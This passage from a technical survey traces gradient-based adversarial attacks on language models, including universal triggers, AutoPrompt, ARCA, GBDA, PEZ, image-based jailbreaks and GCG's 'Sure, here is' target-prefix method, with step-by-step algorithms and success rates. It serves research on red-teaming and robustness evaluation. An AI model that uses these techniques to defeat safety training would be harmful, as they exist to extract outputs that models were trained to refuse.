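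The next step was a single string that works on many inputs, the textual counterpart of the universal image patterns of 2016. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a short sequence of tokens, called a trigger, that produces a chosen output when placed before or after any text. Because the original text stays intact, the trigger does not need to preserve its meaning. They minimised the average loss over a set of inputs,

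$$\min_{t_{\text{adv}}}\ \mathbb E_{t\sim\mathcal T}\big[\mathcal L(\tilde y,\,f(t_{\text{adv}};t))\big],$$

where $t_{\text{adv}}$ is the trigger, $t$ an input from the collection $\mathcal T$, $f$ the model and $\tilde y$ the output that the attacker wants.

The search starts with a filler such as "the the the". For each position in the trigger, it computes the gradient averaged over a batch of inputs and looks for the token that minimises

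$$(e'-e_i)^\top\,\nabla_{e_i}\mathcal L,$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of the current token and $e'$ that of the replacement. This is HotFlip's estimate written in embeddings. Because the embedding table turns one-hot vectors into embeddings, the slope for a vocabulary entry equals the dot product of that entry's embedding with the gradient at the current embedding. (A dot product multiplies two lists number by number and adds up the results.) The vocabulary may hold tens of thousands of tokens, but one dot product for each is still cheaper than a forward pass for each.

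Wallace and colleagues use a beam search that works through the trigger from left to right. At each position they take, for instance, the 20 tokens with the best estimates, measure the true loss of each resulting trigger on the current batch, and keep the best five triggers. They report that testing several candidates "greatly improves results". Keeping several triggers made little difference against classifiers but helped a good deal against models that answer questions about a passage.

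The triggers had their largest effect on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which a model must say whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Adding one word to the second sentence cut accuracy on the implied pairs from 89.94% to 0.55%. Wallace and colleagues computed their triggers on two models, and a third, which used different embeddings, lost even more accuracy. But the triggers largely exploited a known flaw in the data: certain words occur mainly in the contradictory examples, and models learn to rely on them. Picking such words by counting, without a search, cut one model's accuracy on implied pairs to between 1.45% and 3.77%. In the opposite direction, triggers lowered accuracy on contradictory pairs by only 8 to 19 percentage points.

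That kind of bias is a less obvious explanation for the results on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Wallace and colleagues optimised six tokens on the version with 117 million parameters to raise the probability of racist text. Of 100 samples generated after this nonsensical trigger, 63% contained an explicitly racist statement. The trigger includes a word for a racial group, but that word on its own led to explicit racism in only 2% of samples. The same trigger led to explicit racism in 58% of samples from the version with 345 million parameters. These models had not been trained to refuse anything, so the trigger only had to steer them towards a kind of text they had already learned to produce.

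### Checking the estimate before acting on it

The swap estimate is a straight-line prediction about a jump, so it can be far off. Suppose an attacker wants to lower a loss that currently stands at 3.0, and the gradient suggests three swaps:

| Swap | Estimated change | Predicted loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| B | −0.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| C | −0.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

HotFlip picks swap A because it has the lowest estimated loss, but the true loss rises from 3.0 to 3.4. An attacker who runs three more forward passes to measure the true losses picks swap B, which lowers the loss to 2.1.

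The numbers in the example above are invented, but Gil, Chai and colleagues measured the benefit of such a check in *White-to-Black* (2019), using a classifier of abusive comments. Ordinary HotFlip with a beam of ten needed an average of 4.5 character flips to change the classifier's answer. A version that used the gradient only to discard weak candidates, and then ran the classifier on the rest, needed 3.2 flips with a beam of three, but took almost three times as long. To save time, they trained a separate network to imitate the slower attack. They then used this network to attack Google's Perspective, a service that scores comments for toxicity and whose model they could not inspect. After about five flips per comment, Perspective no longer labelled 42% of the 136 toxic comments as toxic.

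Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AUTOPROMPT*, turned the combination of shortlist and check into a general way of writing prompts. They did not intend it as an attack. They wanted to find out what language models know, and a badly worded question can make a model look more ignorant than it is. Their models, BERT and RoBERTa, fill in blanks in a text. AutoPrompt adds a few adjustable tokens near the blank and searches for the ones that make the correct answers most probable over a set of examples. For the token being changed, it first selects the $k$ best candidates by the gradient estimate:

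$$\mathcal V_{\text{cand}}=\underset{w\in\mathcal V}{\text{top-}k}\ \big[\,e_w^\top\,\nabla\log p(y\mid x_{\text{prompt}})\,\big].$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer, $e_w$ is the embedding of token $w$, and the gradient is with respect to the embedding of the token to be replaced. The formula omits HotFlip's second term, the slope for the current token, because it is the same for every replacement and does not affect the ranking. AutoPrompt then runs the model once for each of the $k$ candidates and keeps the prompt that gives the correct answers the highest probability. It never tries a swap ranked below the top $k$, however good its true loss, so it would have found swap B in the table with $k=3$ but tried only swap A with $k=1$.

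On a test of factual knowledge, BERT's top answer was correct 43.3% of the time with AutoPrompt's prompts, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier single prompts and 31.1% for handwritten ones. On film reviews, RoBERTa classified the sentiment with 85.2% accuracy when given the handwritten prompt "this movie was" followed by a blank. The search raised this to 91.4% with "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", which a person would be unlikely to try. Shin and colleagues treat such scores as a lower bound on the knowledge a model contains, since a better prompt might bring out more. Likewise, if an attacker searches for a prompt that produces an answer the model was trained not to give, a failed search does not show that no such prompt exists. Shin and colleagues describe their search as "sometimes brittle".

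When candidates are checked exactly, the gradient only needs to get some good swaps onto the shortlist. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes this combination as having the speed of the gradient and the accuracy of direct testing. GCG later also shortlisted swaps by gradient and tested them exactly but, as *AttnGCG* (2024) explains, it drew its test batch from the shortlists of all positions at once. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026), a trained predictor replaces the backward pass in GCG. The method can tolerate errors in the predicted gradient because it still uses the true loss to choose which token to insert.

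*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) measured how noisy the estimate is on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The paper used the same swap estimate, but to find prompts that strongly activate particular features inside the model rather than to find jailbreaks. Among candidates drawn from the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates, those that improved the prompt were spread almost evenly over the ranks, so rank barely predicted whether a swap would help. The top ranks did account for a disproportionate share of the total improvement, because they occasionally included an unusually good swap. The estimate also systematically undervalued some useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting.

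Part of the error comes from the dot product itself. *TAO-Attack* (2026) points out that the score mixes the direction of a jump with its length. If $g$ is the gradient and $\theta$ the angle between the jump and the direction that lowers the loss fastest, the predicted decrease is

$$-(e_b-e_a)^\top g=\|e_b-e_a\|\,\|g\|\cos\theta.$$

With a gradient of length 1, a jump of length 10 that points mostly sideways ($\cos\theta=0.2$) scores 2.0, while a well-aligned jump of length 2 ($\cos\theta=0.9$) scores 1.8. The long jump ranks higher, although a straight-line prediction is generally less reliable over longer distances.

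### Searching for the prompt and the reply together

In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) tried to improve the estimate rather than only check it. Their method, ARCA (Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent), was meant to help developers find a model's failures before release. The developer might specify the exact output, or only properties of the prompt and output, such as a harmless prompt with an abusive completion. In the second case, ARCA has to find the prompt and the output together. It uses coordinate search, which changes one token position at a time, and like AutoPrompt it shortlists candidates before testing them exactly.

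HotFlip, the triggers and AutoPrompt all take the gradient at the token currently in place. ARCA takes it at several tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, each placed in turn at the position being changed, and averages the results. A candidate $v$ gets the score

$$\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}e_v^\top\,\nabla_{e_{v_j}}F(v_j),$$

where $F$ is the part of the objective that has to be estimated and $v_1,\dots,v_k$ are the random tokens. A swap may look good only because of the slope at the current token, as swap A did in the table. Averaging gives less weight to such local quirks. It costs one batch of gradient computations, with 32 random tokens in the experiments.

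ARCA's other change matters when the search alters the output. Take the prompt "So long and thanks for" with the output "all the fish", and suppose the search wants to replace "the" with some other token $v$. The probability of the whole output splits into two parts:

$$\log p(o\mid x)=\log p(o_{1:i-1},v\mid x)+\log p(o_{i+1:n}\mid x,o_{1:i-1},v).$$

The part with $v$ on the left of the bar measures how well "all" and the new token follow the prompt. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so one forward pass yields this part exactly for the entire vocabulary. The other part measures how well "fish" follows the new token, and only this part needs the gradient estimate. AutoPrompt estimates both parts by gradient, but the gradient carries no information about how well a token fits what comes before it. Nothing follows the last token, "fish", so the gradient of the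 output's log probability is zero at that position and gives no basis for choosing a token that makes the output likely.

Jones and colleagues compared ARCA with AutoPrompt and with GBDA, a 2021 attack based on continuous relaxation. In one set of tests, each algorithm had to find a prompt that made the 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2 produce a given output as its most likely continuation. The prompt could not contain any token from the output, so that the search could not succeed by getting the model to repeat the prompt.

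| Required output from GPT-2 | ARCA | AutoPrompt | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A given toxic comment of three tokens | 58% | 29% | 4% |
| The name of a given US senator | 72% | 58% | at most 5% |
| The same, with a prompt in lower case | 55% | 30% | at most 5% |

The figures for toxic comments leave out every comment that none of the algorithms ever produced. Counting those comments, all three algorithms failed more often than they succeeded. Some of the excluded comments may be impossible to produce with any prompt, so neither way of counting is obviously right, but ARCA beats AutoPrompt either way. Because the output was fixed in these tests, the exact term played no part in the ranking, and Jones and colleagues credit the whole improvement to averaging.

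The exact term determined which method succeeded in the tests where the output could also change. In searches for a non-toxic prompt with a toxic completion, ARCA reliably found examples on GPT-2 at every length tested, while AutoPrompt never found one. Jones and colleagues also took 100 of the prompts found on GPT-2 in the fixed-output tests and gave them to the much larger GPT-3. It began its reply with the same token in half of the cases and produced a toxic reply in a fifth.

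By March 2023, a gradient search could often find, within seconds, a prompt that made GPT-2 produce a specific short output. But GPT-2 had no refusal training, and ARCA failed when Carlini and colleagues tried it on chat models a few months later.

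## 2021 to June 2023: Why text attacks failed against chat models

ARCA and its predecessors always keep real tokens in the string and use the gradient only to choose which swaps to try. A continuous relaxation drops that restriction during the search. Each position holds an adjustable mixture of tokens, ordinary gradient descent lowers the loss, and the mixtures become text only at the end. The search can therefore make small adjustments to every position at once, as an image attack does with pixels. He and Glass tried a version in 2018, but all their successes disappeared when they rounded the results to real words. Two later methods, GBDA and PEZ, take account of real tokens during the search.

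### A table of probabilities in place of a string

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) introduced the Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA) in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*. GBDA optimises a table $\Theta$ with one row for each position in the text and one column for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns each row into probabilities, and drawing one token from every row produces a text. The goal is to find a table such that texts drawn from it usually fool the model.

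A random draw gives gradient descent nothing to work with, because a tiny change in a probability usually leaves the drawn token the same. GBDA therefore replaces the draw with a smooth imitation called the Gumbel-softmax:

$$(\tilde\pi_i)_j=\frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{i,j}+g_{i,j})/T\big)}{\sum_{v=1}^{V}\exp\big((\Theta_{i,v}+g_{i,v})/T\big)}.$$

Here $\Theta_{i,j}$ is the score of token $j$ at position $i$, and $g_{i,j}$ is fresh random noise from the Gumbel distribution. With this noise, the probability that a token has the highest total of score and noise is exactly its softmax probability. The formula produces a mixture of tokens in which the one with the highest total has the largest share, and the temperature $T$ sets how large that share is.

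Suppose a row has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "all", "the" and "your", and the noise added to them is 0.1, 0.6 and −0.3. The totals are 2.1, 1.6 and −0.3. At a temperature of 1, the mixture is 59% "all", 36% "the" and 5% "your". At a temperature of 0.1, it is more than 99% "all". The model's input is the average of the three embeddings, weighted by their shares of the mixture. Every step from the table to the loss is now smooth, so the attacker can compute a gradient for the table.

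At a temperature near zero, the mixtures are almost real tokens, but they hardly respond to small changes in the scores, so most draws give a gradient close to zero. At higher temperatures the gradient is more useful, but it applies to blends that no text can contain. Because a low loss on mixtures does not guarantee a working text, GBDA finishes by drawing real texts from the table and testing them until one succeeds.

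This worked very well on text classifiers. Guo and colleagues started from ordinary texts and added penalties for unnatural wording and changes of meaning. With up to 100 draws per text, they cut BERT's accuracy on news stories from 95.1% to 2.5%, and they cut accuracy to below 10% for almost every model and task they tried. Only one practical problem was specific to text. The search might choose the tokens "jui" and "cy", but the tokenizer may split the resulting word "juicy" into "juic" and "y". This affected about 2% of tokens and rarely spoiled an attack.

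A chat model is a harder target for such a search. An attack on a classifier starts with most of the table's probability on the original words, needs only a few changes, and succeeds with any wrong label. An attacker who wants particular words from a chat model may have to fill 20 or 30 positions from scratch. GBDA also draws each position independently, although tokens have to fit together. Suppose "all the" and "no more" both work at two adjacent positions, but "all more" and "no the" do not. If the table is split evenly at both positions, half of the draws give a working pair. With ten such pairs, only one draw in 1,024 gets them all right. Further optimisation can shift the probability to one option, but only if the gradient favours one.

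### Gradients taken at real tokens

*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Goldblum and colleagues, 2023) is about generating prompts automatically, mainly for image generators. A "hard" prompt is made of real tokens, and a "soft" prompt is made of embeddings that can be adjusted freely. Some earlier methods took a gradient step on the embeddings and then moved each one back to the nearest real token. If the step is too small to bring an embedding closer to a different token than to its original one, the embedding returns to where it started and the search stalls.

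Their method, PEZ, keeps a soft prompt $P$ in the background and rounds only a copy of it:

$$P'=\mathrm{Proj}(P),\qquad P\leftarrow P-\gamma\,\nabla_{P'}L(P').$$

$\mathrm{Proj}$ replaces every embedding with that of the nearest token, and $\gamma$ is the step size. PEZ computes the gradient at $P'$, which is real text, but applies the step to $P$. Suppose two tokens are at 0 and 1 on a line, and each step moves 0.1 to the right. A method that starts at 0 and rounds after every step stays at 0. In PEZ the steps add up, so after six of them $P$ is at 0.6 and the rounded copy is at 1. Wen and colleagues took the idea from the training of neural networks whose weights can have only a few values, such as −1 and 1.

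In a test on film reviews, PEZ improved only slightly on rounding at every step. GPT-2 Large classified the sentiment correctly 88.1% of the time with a PEZ prompt, 87.6% with a prompt found by rounding at every step, and 80.8% with no learned prompt. A soft prompt reached 93.4%, so restricting the prompt to real tokens lowered accuracy by over five percentage points even on this easy task. But hard prompts also work on other models, where the soft prompt could not be tried because each model has its own embeddings.

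PEZ also moves to whichever token becomes nearest without first measuring the loss there. AutoPrompt does make that check, which is why it was more reliable than HotFlip.

In July 2023, Zou and colleagues tested both relaxations, GBDA and PEZ, on Vicuna-7B and Llama 2-7B-Chat. They tried to make each model output 100 harmful strings exactly, using 20 adjustable tokens, 500 steps and 16 random starts per string. Both methods failed on every string. Later versions did much better, so relaxation itself could work.

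### A good point with no good token nearby

The difficulty is easier to see if each embedding has only two numbers, so that every token is a point on a sheet of paper. In this example, four tokens are at the corners of a square with 4 cm sides. The loss is 5 at the bottom left, 6 at the bottom right and the top left, and 2 at the top right. The loss falls to 0.1 in a narrow pit inside the square, 1.5 cm to the right of the bottom-left corner and 1.5 cm above it.

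Gradient descent that starts near the pit slides into it. The attacker then has to choose a token. The nearest token, at the bottom left, is 2.1 cm away, far outside the pit, and has a loss of 5. The best available token is at the top right, the corner farthest from the pit, and the search gave the attacker no reason to look there. With images, by contrast, rounding moves each pixel so little that the result usually stays in the pit.

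Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, which leaves far more room between tokens. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed how little the nearest tokens reveal about what a point does. They trained soft prompts for five classification tasks on GPT-2 Large, with a penalty for straying from a chosen text unrelated to the task. They used 62 such texts, including instructions for other tasks and random sentences. The nearest tokens typically matched at least 94% of the chosen text, yet accuracy fell by less than 2% compared with a soft prompt trained without the penalty. A soft prompt that makes the model classify film reviews can therefore sit next to an instruction to do something else. The researchers searched for these cases deliberately, so an ordinary search need not end in one, but the result shows that text near a point does not always behave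 like that point.

One possible reason, according to *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025), is that a language model sees only the embeddings of real tokens in training, so nothing teaches it to behave smoothly between them. The gap between soft prompts and text remains in 2026. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) analysed a soft prompt that improved a model's mathematics, mainly by making it check intermediate results. The prompt's vectors could not be read as words, and written instructions with the same intent did not reproduce the effect.

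### Free embeddings break models but do not fit in a chat box

An attacker could skip the rounding and feed the optimised embeddings straight into the model. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) found that this gets past safety training more efficiently than searching for text or even retraining the model to remove its refusals.

A user of a chat service cannot carry out this attack, because the chat box accepts only text, and text produces only embeddings that are in the model's table. The attacker has to run a copy of the model, so the attack is a concern for models published for download.

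Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, quantified the difference between attacking tokens and attacking embeddings. A token chosen from a vocabulary of about 50,000 carries roughly 16 bits of information, while an embedding of 512 16-bit numbers can hold 8,192 bits. On a language model with 70 million parameters, Fort first replaced tokens, trying the whole vocabulary at each position in turn, and needed about 12 replacements to force one randomly chosen output token half of the time. When Fort adjusted embeddings instead, changing a single position was enough to control about 24 output tokens.

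Fort estimated that the two attacks had similar power per bit of input, within a factor of two. If that holds more widely, text attacks are weaker partly because text gives the attacker fewer bits to control, however good the search is. But Fort's token search visited each position only once, so a better search might have needed fewer tokens.

### ARCA and GBDA against chat models

In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues asked whether safety training holds up against inputs built by an optimiser. They gave the attacker full access to the model's weights and did not require the input to look natural. An attack counted as successful if the model's reply contained a chosen toxic phrase of one to three tokens. The researchers took the phrases from Jones and colleagues' collection and placed each attack inside a harmless conversation from a public dataset.

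The attacker could add 30 tokens before or after the user's question. The targets were GPT-2, LLaMA and Vicuna. GPT-2 had no chat or safety training. The paper describes LLaMA as trained to chat but not aligned. Vicuna is a version of LLaMA with further training meant to prevent toxic replies.

| Model | ARCA, before the question | ARCA, after the question | GBDA, before the question | GBDA, after the question |
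|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

Even the low figures for Vicuna slightly overstate the attacks' success, because the test checked only for the phrase. In one case Vicuna swore at the user, then said it was kidding and explained that it was programmed to be polite.

Carlini and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the chat format. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the attacker's text came directly before the output, so an attacker who wanted the word "fish" could write "So long and thanks for all the" and rely on ordinary word associations. In a chat, the fixed marker that opens the assistant's turn always separates the attacker's text from the reply, so that text has to influence the reply from further back. Chat models are also trained to write an assistant's answer after the marker rather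 than finish the user's sentence.

The table supports this only in part. GPT-2 received the same format, and ARCA still succeeded on it most of the time, perhaps because the marker had no special meaning for a model without chat training. Distance mattered a great deal for LLaMA, where the success rate fell from 61% to 2% when the question stood between the attack and the reply. That was lower than Vicuna's 6%, even though LLaMA had no safety training, so a low success rate alone does not show that safety training works. The best evidence that Vicuna's training helped is that ARCA, when placed after the question, succeeded 61% of the time on LLaMA but only 8% on Vicuna.

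The distance between the attack and the output also matters less when the attacker has more control. In Fort's experiments with embeddings, putting up to 100 random tokens between them made no visible difference.

### Was the model robust or the attack weak?

An attack can fail because no input produces the unwanted output, or because the search missed one that does. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, had devised a way to tell these cases apart for image classifiers. They retrained only the last layer of a defended network, so that every test image had at least one adversarial version within the allowed changes. Then they ran the attack that the defence's designers had used. If it failed to find these adversarial images, its failure against the original network was no reason to trust the defence.

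The original attacks failed this test for 11 of 13 published defences. Other researchers had already broken nine of the 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two with stronger attacks. They compare a failed test to an error in a proof, which means the proof no longer supports the theorem but doesn't show that the theorem is false.

Carlini and colleagues adapted the idea to text by first using brute force to find inputs that worked. They took fragments of Wikipedia text and put different strings in front of each, trying every possible string where they could and up to a million random ones where there were too many. Some fragments nearly always produce the same next token from GPT-2, as "Barack" does with "Obama", but the text before them can change this. After "The first name [Barack", GPT-2 may close the bracket instead. For each fragment of this kind, they made the rarest output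 the target. The attack then had to produce that output using any string as long as the one brute force had found. The fragment stayed between the attacker's string and the output, much like the fixed marker in a chat.

They built eight sets of such problems, in which the attacker controlled 2 to 20 tokens and the target had a one-in-a-million probability. They also let the attacks use strings longer than the known solution.

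| Length allowed, relative to the known solution | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as long | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as long | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as long | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Every problem had a solution, so a perfect search would have scored 100%. Even with ten times the tokens, ARCA failed on more than two thirds of the problems. If one random string in a million works, a million blind guesses succeed with a probability of $1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or about 63%. A million guesses take far more computation than a gradient search usually uses, so this is not a fair comparison. Still, when an attack misses most solutions of this kind, we cannot conclude from its failure that a model has none.

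The test used GPT-2 because brute force on larger models required too much computation, and its targets were harmless words. Carlini and colleagues argue that an attack that fails on GPT-2 is unlikely to do better on an aligned model, which should be harder to attack. They stress that ARCA and GBDA had largely succeeded at the tasks they were designed for. The results undermine the inference that Vicuna must be hard to break if ARCA rarely breaks it. They do not show how many strings would break Vicuna, or whether those strings are as rare as the targets in the test.

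### Pictures succeeded where text failed

Some chat models accept images as well as text. In the open models of the time, a vision network turned the picture into a list of numbers, and another component converted these into vectors of the same kind as token embeddings, which the language model processed along with the text. An attacker could therefore use the normal image input to give the model something close to a soft prompt. Pixels can change in small steps, and an attacker with the weights can compute the gradient from the reply back to each pixel.

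Carlini and colleagues attacked four such models: two versions of Mini GPT-4 (an open project, not an OpenAI model), LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter. They started from random noise and ran at most 500 steps of projected gradient descent to make the reply begin with a chosen toxic phrase. The attack succeeded every time on all four models, whatever the user had asked.

They set practically no limit on how far the picture could change, but small changes were enough. The average change, measured as the Euclidean distance from the starting image, was 0.86 for LLaVA and between 2.5 and 3.9 for the other three. The paper calls LLaVA ten times more vulnerable than the others, although these averages differ by a factor of three to five. By either figure, models with similar designs can differ noticeably in how easy they are to attack.

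The attack fixed only the first words of the reply, and the model supplied the rest. When asked for a vile letter to a neighbour, Mini GPT-4 normally wrote a polite complaint about noise, but with an adversarial picture it wrote a page of abuse. It normally refused to explain how to get away with a crime, but with such a picture it gave advice, though of poor quality. The method relied on a model's tendency to continue once it has begun to comply, which text attacks with a target prefix later used too.

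The comparison with text is unusually direct because Mini GPT-4 contains a Vicuna model, and its developers left Vicuna's weights unchanged when they added vision. The same kind of safety training that held ARCA to 6% to 8% gave no protection against pictures. The most likely explanation is that the picture gave the attacker a continuous input and far more control. The training had not removed the model's ability to produce toxic replies.

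### The conjecture, and how well the evidence supported it

Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better optimisation attack on text might make an aligned language model produce harmful output. Their reasons were that image attacks had found embeddings that produce such output, and that existing text attacks missed solutions known to exist.

The second reason removes an argument against the conjecture but adds little in its favour. If a metal detector misses coins that someone buried as a test, its failure to find coins elsewhere in the field is no evidence of whether there are any.

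The first reason is positive evidence, but it is incomplete, because an image can produce vectors that no text can, and a model might misbehave only on those. This is a real possibility. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) cites a finding by Bailey and colleagues that soft prompts are out of distribution compared with the embeddings in the vocabulary. The image experiments therefore could not settle whether a working text attack existed.

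Other evidence closed much of that gap. People had already jailbroken chat models by hand with ordinary sentences, so text that defeats safety training certainly existed for some models and requests. Thirty tokens were also not obviously too few. Fort later had to replace about 17 tokens to force two random output tokens and 33 to force four, while Carlini and colleagues' targets were one to three tokens long. Fort's model was small and had no safety training, so these figures are only a rough guide.

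By June 2023, nobody had shown that an algorithm could find such text with a reasonable amount of computation. ARCA was the strongest search in the comparison, but more tokens had raised its score on the known-solution test only to 30.6%. The conjecture that an improved attack may succeed was modest enough to be likely, but the paper did not indicate what the improvement would be. Zou and colleagues, including Carlini and Nasr, published an improved attack the following month.

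## July 2023: Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Zou and colleagues called their improved attack Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) and described it as a simple extension of AutoPrompt. They said that all its main elements already existed in very similar forms. Their contribution was to combine a target that suits chat models, a search that considers every position in the suffix at each step, and a way to optimise one suffix for many requests. In July, GCG got Vicuna-7B to go along with 99 of 100 harmful requests, whereas in June ARCA had rarely made Vicuna produce a chosen toxic phrase.

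### Aiming at the first words of the reply

Zou and colleagues targeted only the opening of the model's reply, in which it agrees and repeats the request. They decided against choosing a complete harmful answer and optimising the input until the model reproduced it word for word, for two reasons. Most requests have many possible answers, and the model may give another answer a much higher probability than the chosen one. A complete answer also fits only one request, and they wanted a suffix that works on many.

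As a harmless stand-in, imagine a chat model trained never to give away the ending of a film. The user writes "Tell me how the film ends", followed by the adversarial suffix. The target prefix is "Sure, here is how the film ends". The loss is the negative log probability of this prefix, which splits into one term for each of its $H$ tokens:

$$\mathcal L(x_{1:n})=-\sum_{i=1}^{H}\log p\big(x^{\star}_{n+i}\mid x_{1:n},\,x^{\star}_{n+1:n+i-1}\big).$$

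Here $x_{1:n}$ is everything before the reply, including the request, the suffix and the chat markers, and $x^{\star}$ is the target. Because the attacker knows the target in advance, they can append it to the prompt and compute the probability of every target token, given the tokens before it, in a single forward pass. Carlini and colleagues had used the same shortcut in June, because optimising for a long reply that isn't fixed in advance requires a forward pass for each token.

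Suppose the film model normally opens with an apology, so "Sure" has a probability of 0.001. After "Sure", the rest of the prefix has a probability of 0.2. The loss is then 6.9 + 1.6 = 8.5, and most of it comes from the first word.

The target repeats the request after "Sure". In attacks with pictures, the first token alone had often been enough, but Zou and colleagues warn that with text, a suffix optimised for "Sure" alone may simply cancel the request. If the suffix amounts to "never mind, tell me a joke", the model will probably reply "Sure" and tell a joke. Suppose this suffix raises the probability of "Sure" to 0.9 but lowers that of the rest of the prefix to 0.0001. The loss on "Sure" alone falls from 6.9 to 0.1, but the loss on the full prefix rises to 0.1 + 9.2 = 9.3, so a search that uses the full prefix will avoid this suffix.

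The target leaves the actual answer open, so the attack relies on the model continuing to comply once it has agreed. The picture attacks had also exploited this tendency. People who wrote jailbreaks by hand knew about it too, and some told the model to start its reply with "Sure". According to Zou and colleagues, this instruction works only marginally in practice. An optimiser can instead measure how probable the opening is and keep changing the suffix until it becomes likely.

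A low loss is not the same as a harmful answer. The model may produce the prefix and then backtrack, as Vicuna did in June when it swore at a user and then said it was kidding. It may also comply but begin with different words, which the loss does not reward. Researchers have kept using the loss anyway. *Claudini* (2026), which compares more than 30 attacks of this type, uses the same formula under the name "token-forcing loss".

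### One step of the search

GCG starts from an arbitrary suffix, such as a row of exclamation marks, and changes one token per step. A step goes as follows:

1. Run the model forward and backward once, with the target prefix attached to the prompt. This gives a slope for every vocabulary entry at every position in the suffix.
2. For each position, shortlist the $k$ tokens with the most negative slopes.
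3. Make $B$ copies of the current suffix. In each copy, choose a position at random and replace its token with a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on every copy and compute its true loss.
5. Keep the copy with the lowest loss and go back to step 1.

In symbols, the shortlist for position $i$ is

$$\mathcal X_i=\text{Top-}k\big(-\nabla_{e_{x_i}}\mathcal L(x_{1:n})\big),$$

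where $e_{x_i}$ is the one-hot vector of the token currently at that position. This is HotFlip's estimate again, without the term for the current token.

The published algorithm always moves to the best of the new copies, even when the current suffix has a lower loss than any of them. The loss can therefore rise between steps, which lets the search leave a suffix that no single swap in the batch improves.

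Zou and colleagues used a suffix of 20 tokens, with $k=256$, $B=512$ and 500 steps. Vocabulary size depends on the model. *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a plain-language account of the method by Zou, Wang and colleagues, gives a figure of about 32,000 tokens for models like Llama. The table compares GCG's budget with two more thorough searches.

| Swaps tested at each step | Per step | In 500 steps |
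|---|---|---|
| Every token at every position | 640,000 | 320 million |
| Every shortlisted token (20 × 256) | 5,120 | 2.56 million |
| GCG's random sample | 512 | 256,000 |

GCG also needs 500 backward passes, which add little to the total. Testing every swap would take more evaluations in the first step than GCG uses in its entire run.

Even GCG is slow. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks, reports that GCG takes 20 minutes to attack one request on a 7-billion-parameter model using an A100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia. At the same speed per evaluation, 500 steps of the exhaustive search would take about 17 days. Zou and colleagues say that exhaustive greedy search typically performs well but requires too much computation in most settings, so GCG is best seen as an approximation of it that needs much less computation.

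### What the gradient and the random draw each contribute

GCG combines gradient guidance with random search. It uses the gradient to rule out more than 99% of the possible swaps before testing any of them on the model. It then tests a random sample of the remaining swaps and keeps the one with the lowest exact loss.

Measurements by Cardoso and colleagues on Gemma 2 2B suggest that GCG loses little by drawing swaps at random from the shortlist instead of testing the 512 with the best estimates. Rank hardly mattered among the tokens with the best estimates, but when they drew replacements from the whole vocabulary, tokens with better estimates improved the prompt more often. The estimate is therefore useful for choosing the shortlist but much less so for ranking the tokens on it. Their prompts were meant to activate features inside the model, so the exact pattern may differ for GCG's usual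 loss.

The draw also doesn't need to include the best swap, because a search that takes 500 steps can do well with a very good swap at each step. With 512 draws from 5,120 shortlisted swaps, the probability of including the single best one is $1-(1-1/5120)^{512}$, or about 10%, but the probability of including at least one from the best 1% is $1-0.99^{512}$, or 99.4%.

Randomness can also keep the search from getting stuck in a loop. If the search returns to a suffix it has already visited, it will test a different batch of swaps and may take another path. If it always tested the 512 top-ranked swaps, it could keep returning to the same suffixes.

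GCG's results depend on luck. Cardoso and colleagues ran it several times from the same starting prompts on a set of difficult features. The final activations typically differed by 20% of the strongest activation found in a large collection of ordinary text. Starting from a prompt written by a language model also led to a better result than starting from random tokens in 62% of cases. One failed run of GCG is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, and even a successful run gives little indication of how often the attack works.

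### Why it helps to consider every position

AutoPrompt also shortlists tokens by gradient and tests them exactly, but it chooses the position to change before testing. GCG spreads the same number of tests over all positions. Zou and colleagues call this a "seemingly minor change" with a surprisingly large effect.

For example, suppose the suffix has two tokens, the current loss is 3.0, each position has two shortlisted tokens, and the attacker can run only two tests per step.

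| Swap | True loss |
|---|---|
| Position 1, token A | 2.9 |
| Position 1, token B | 3.1 |
| Position 2, token C | 2.2 |
| Position 2, token D | 2.6 |

AutoPrompt can reach 2.9 at best if it has chosen position 1, so the step achieves almost nothing, and 2.2 if it has chosen position 2. If each position is equally likely, the average is 2.55. GCG tests two of the four swaps at random, so there are six possible pairs. Only the pair of A and B leaves it with 2.9. Three of the six pairs include C, the best swap, and the average over all six is 2.45.

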